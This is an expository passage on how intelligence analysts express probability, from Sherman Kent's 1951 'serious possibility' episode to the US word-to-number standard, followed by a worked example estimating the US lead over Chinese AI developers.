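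Analysts can agree on a word for probability and mean different odds by it. In 1951 American intelligence warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. US intelligence agencies now follow a standard that ties words to numbers, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. It also requires analysts to keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence, because the two often differ.

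For the worked example, a statement to an official might run like this. American developers almost certainly have a better model than any Chinese developer in December 2026. The lead is probably between 5 and 12 months, counting unreleased models. Confidence that there is a lead is high because several testers have found one, but confidence in its size is low because nobody outside the companies can see what they are holding back. This estimate doesn't cover the PLA, which is probably years behind in wide use of AI targeting but could still do well in a short fight near its own coast.

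The analyst should also tell the official what would change the estimate and when it will next be reviewed. The end of March 2027 would be a sensible date, since the license deadline is in February and new models are due from Z.ai and Moonshot.
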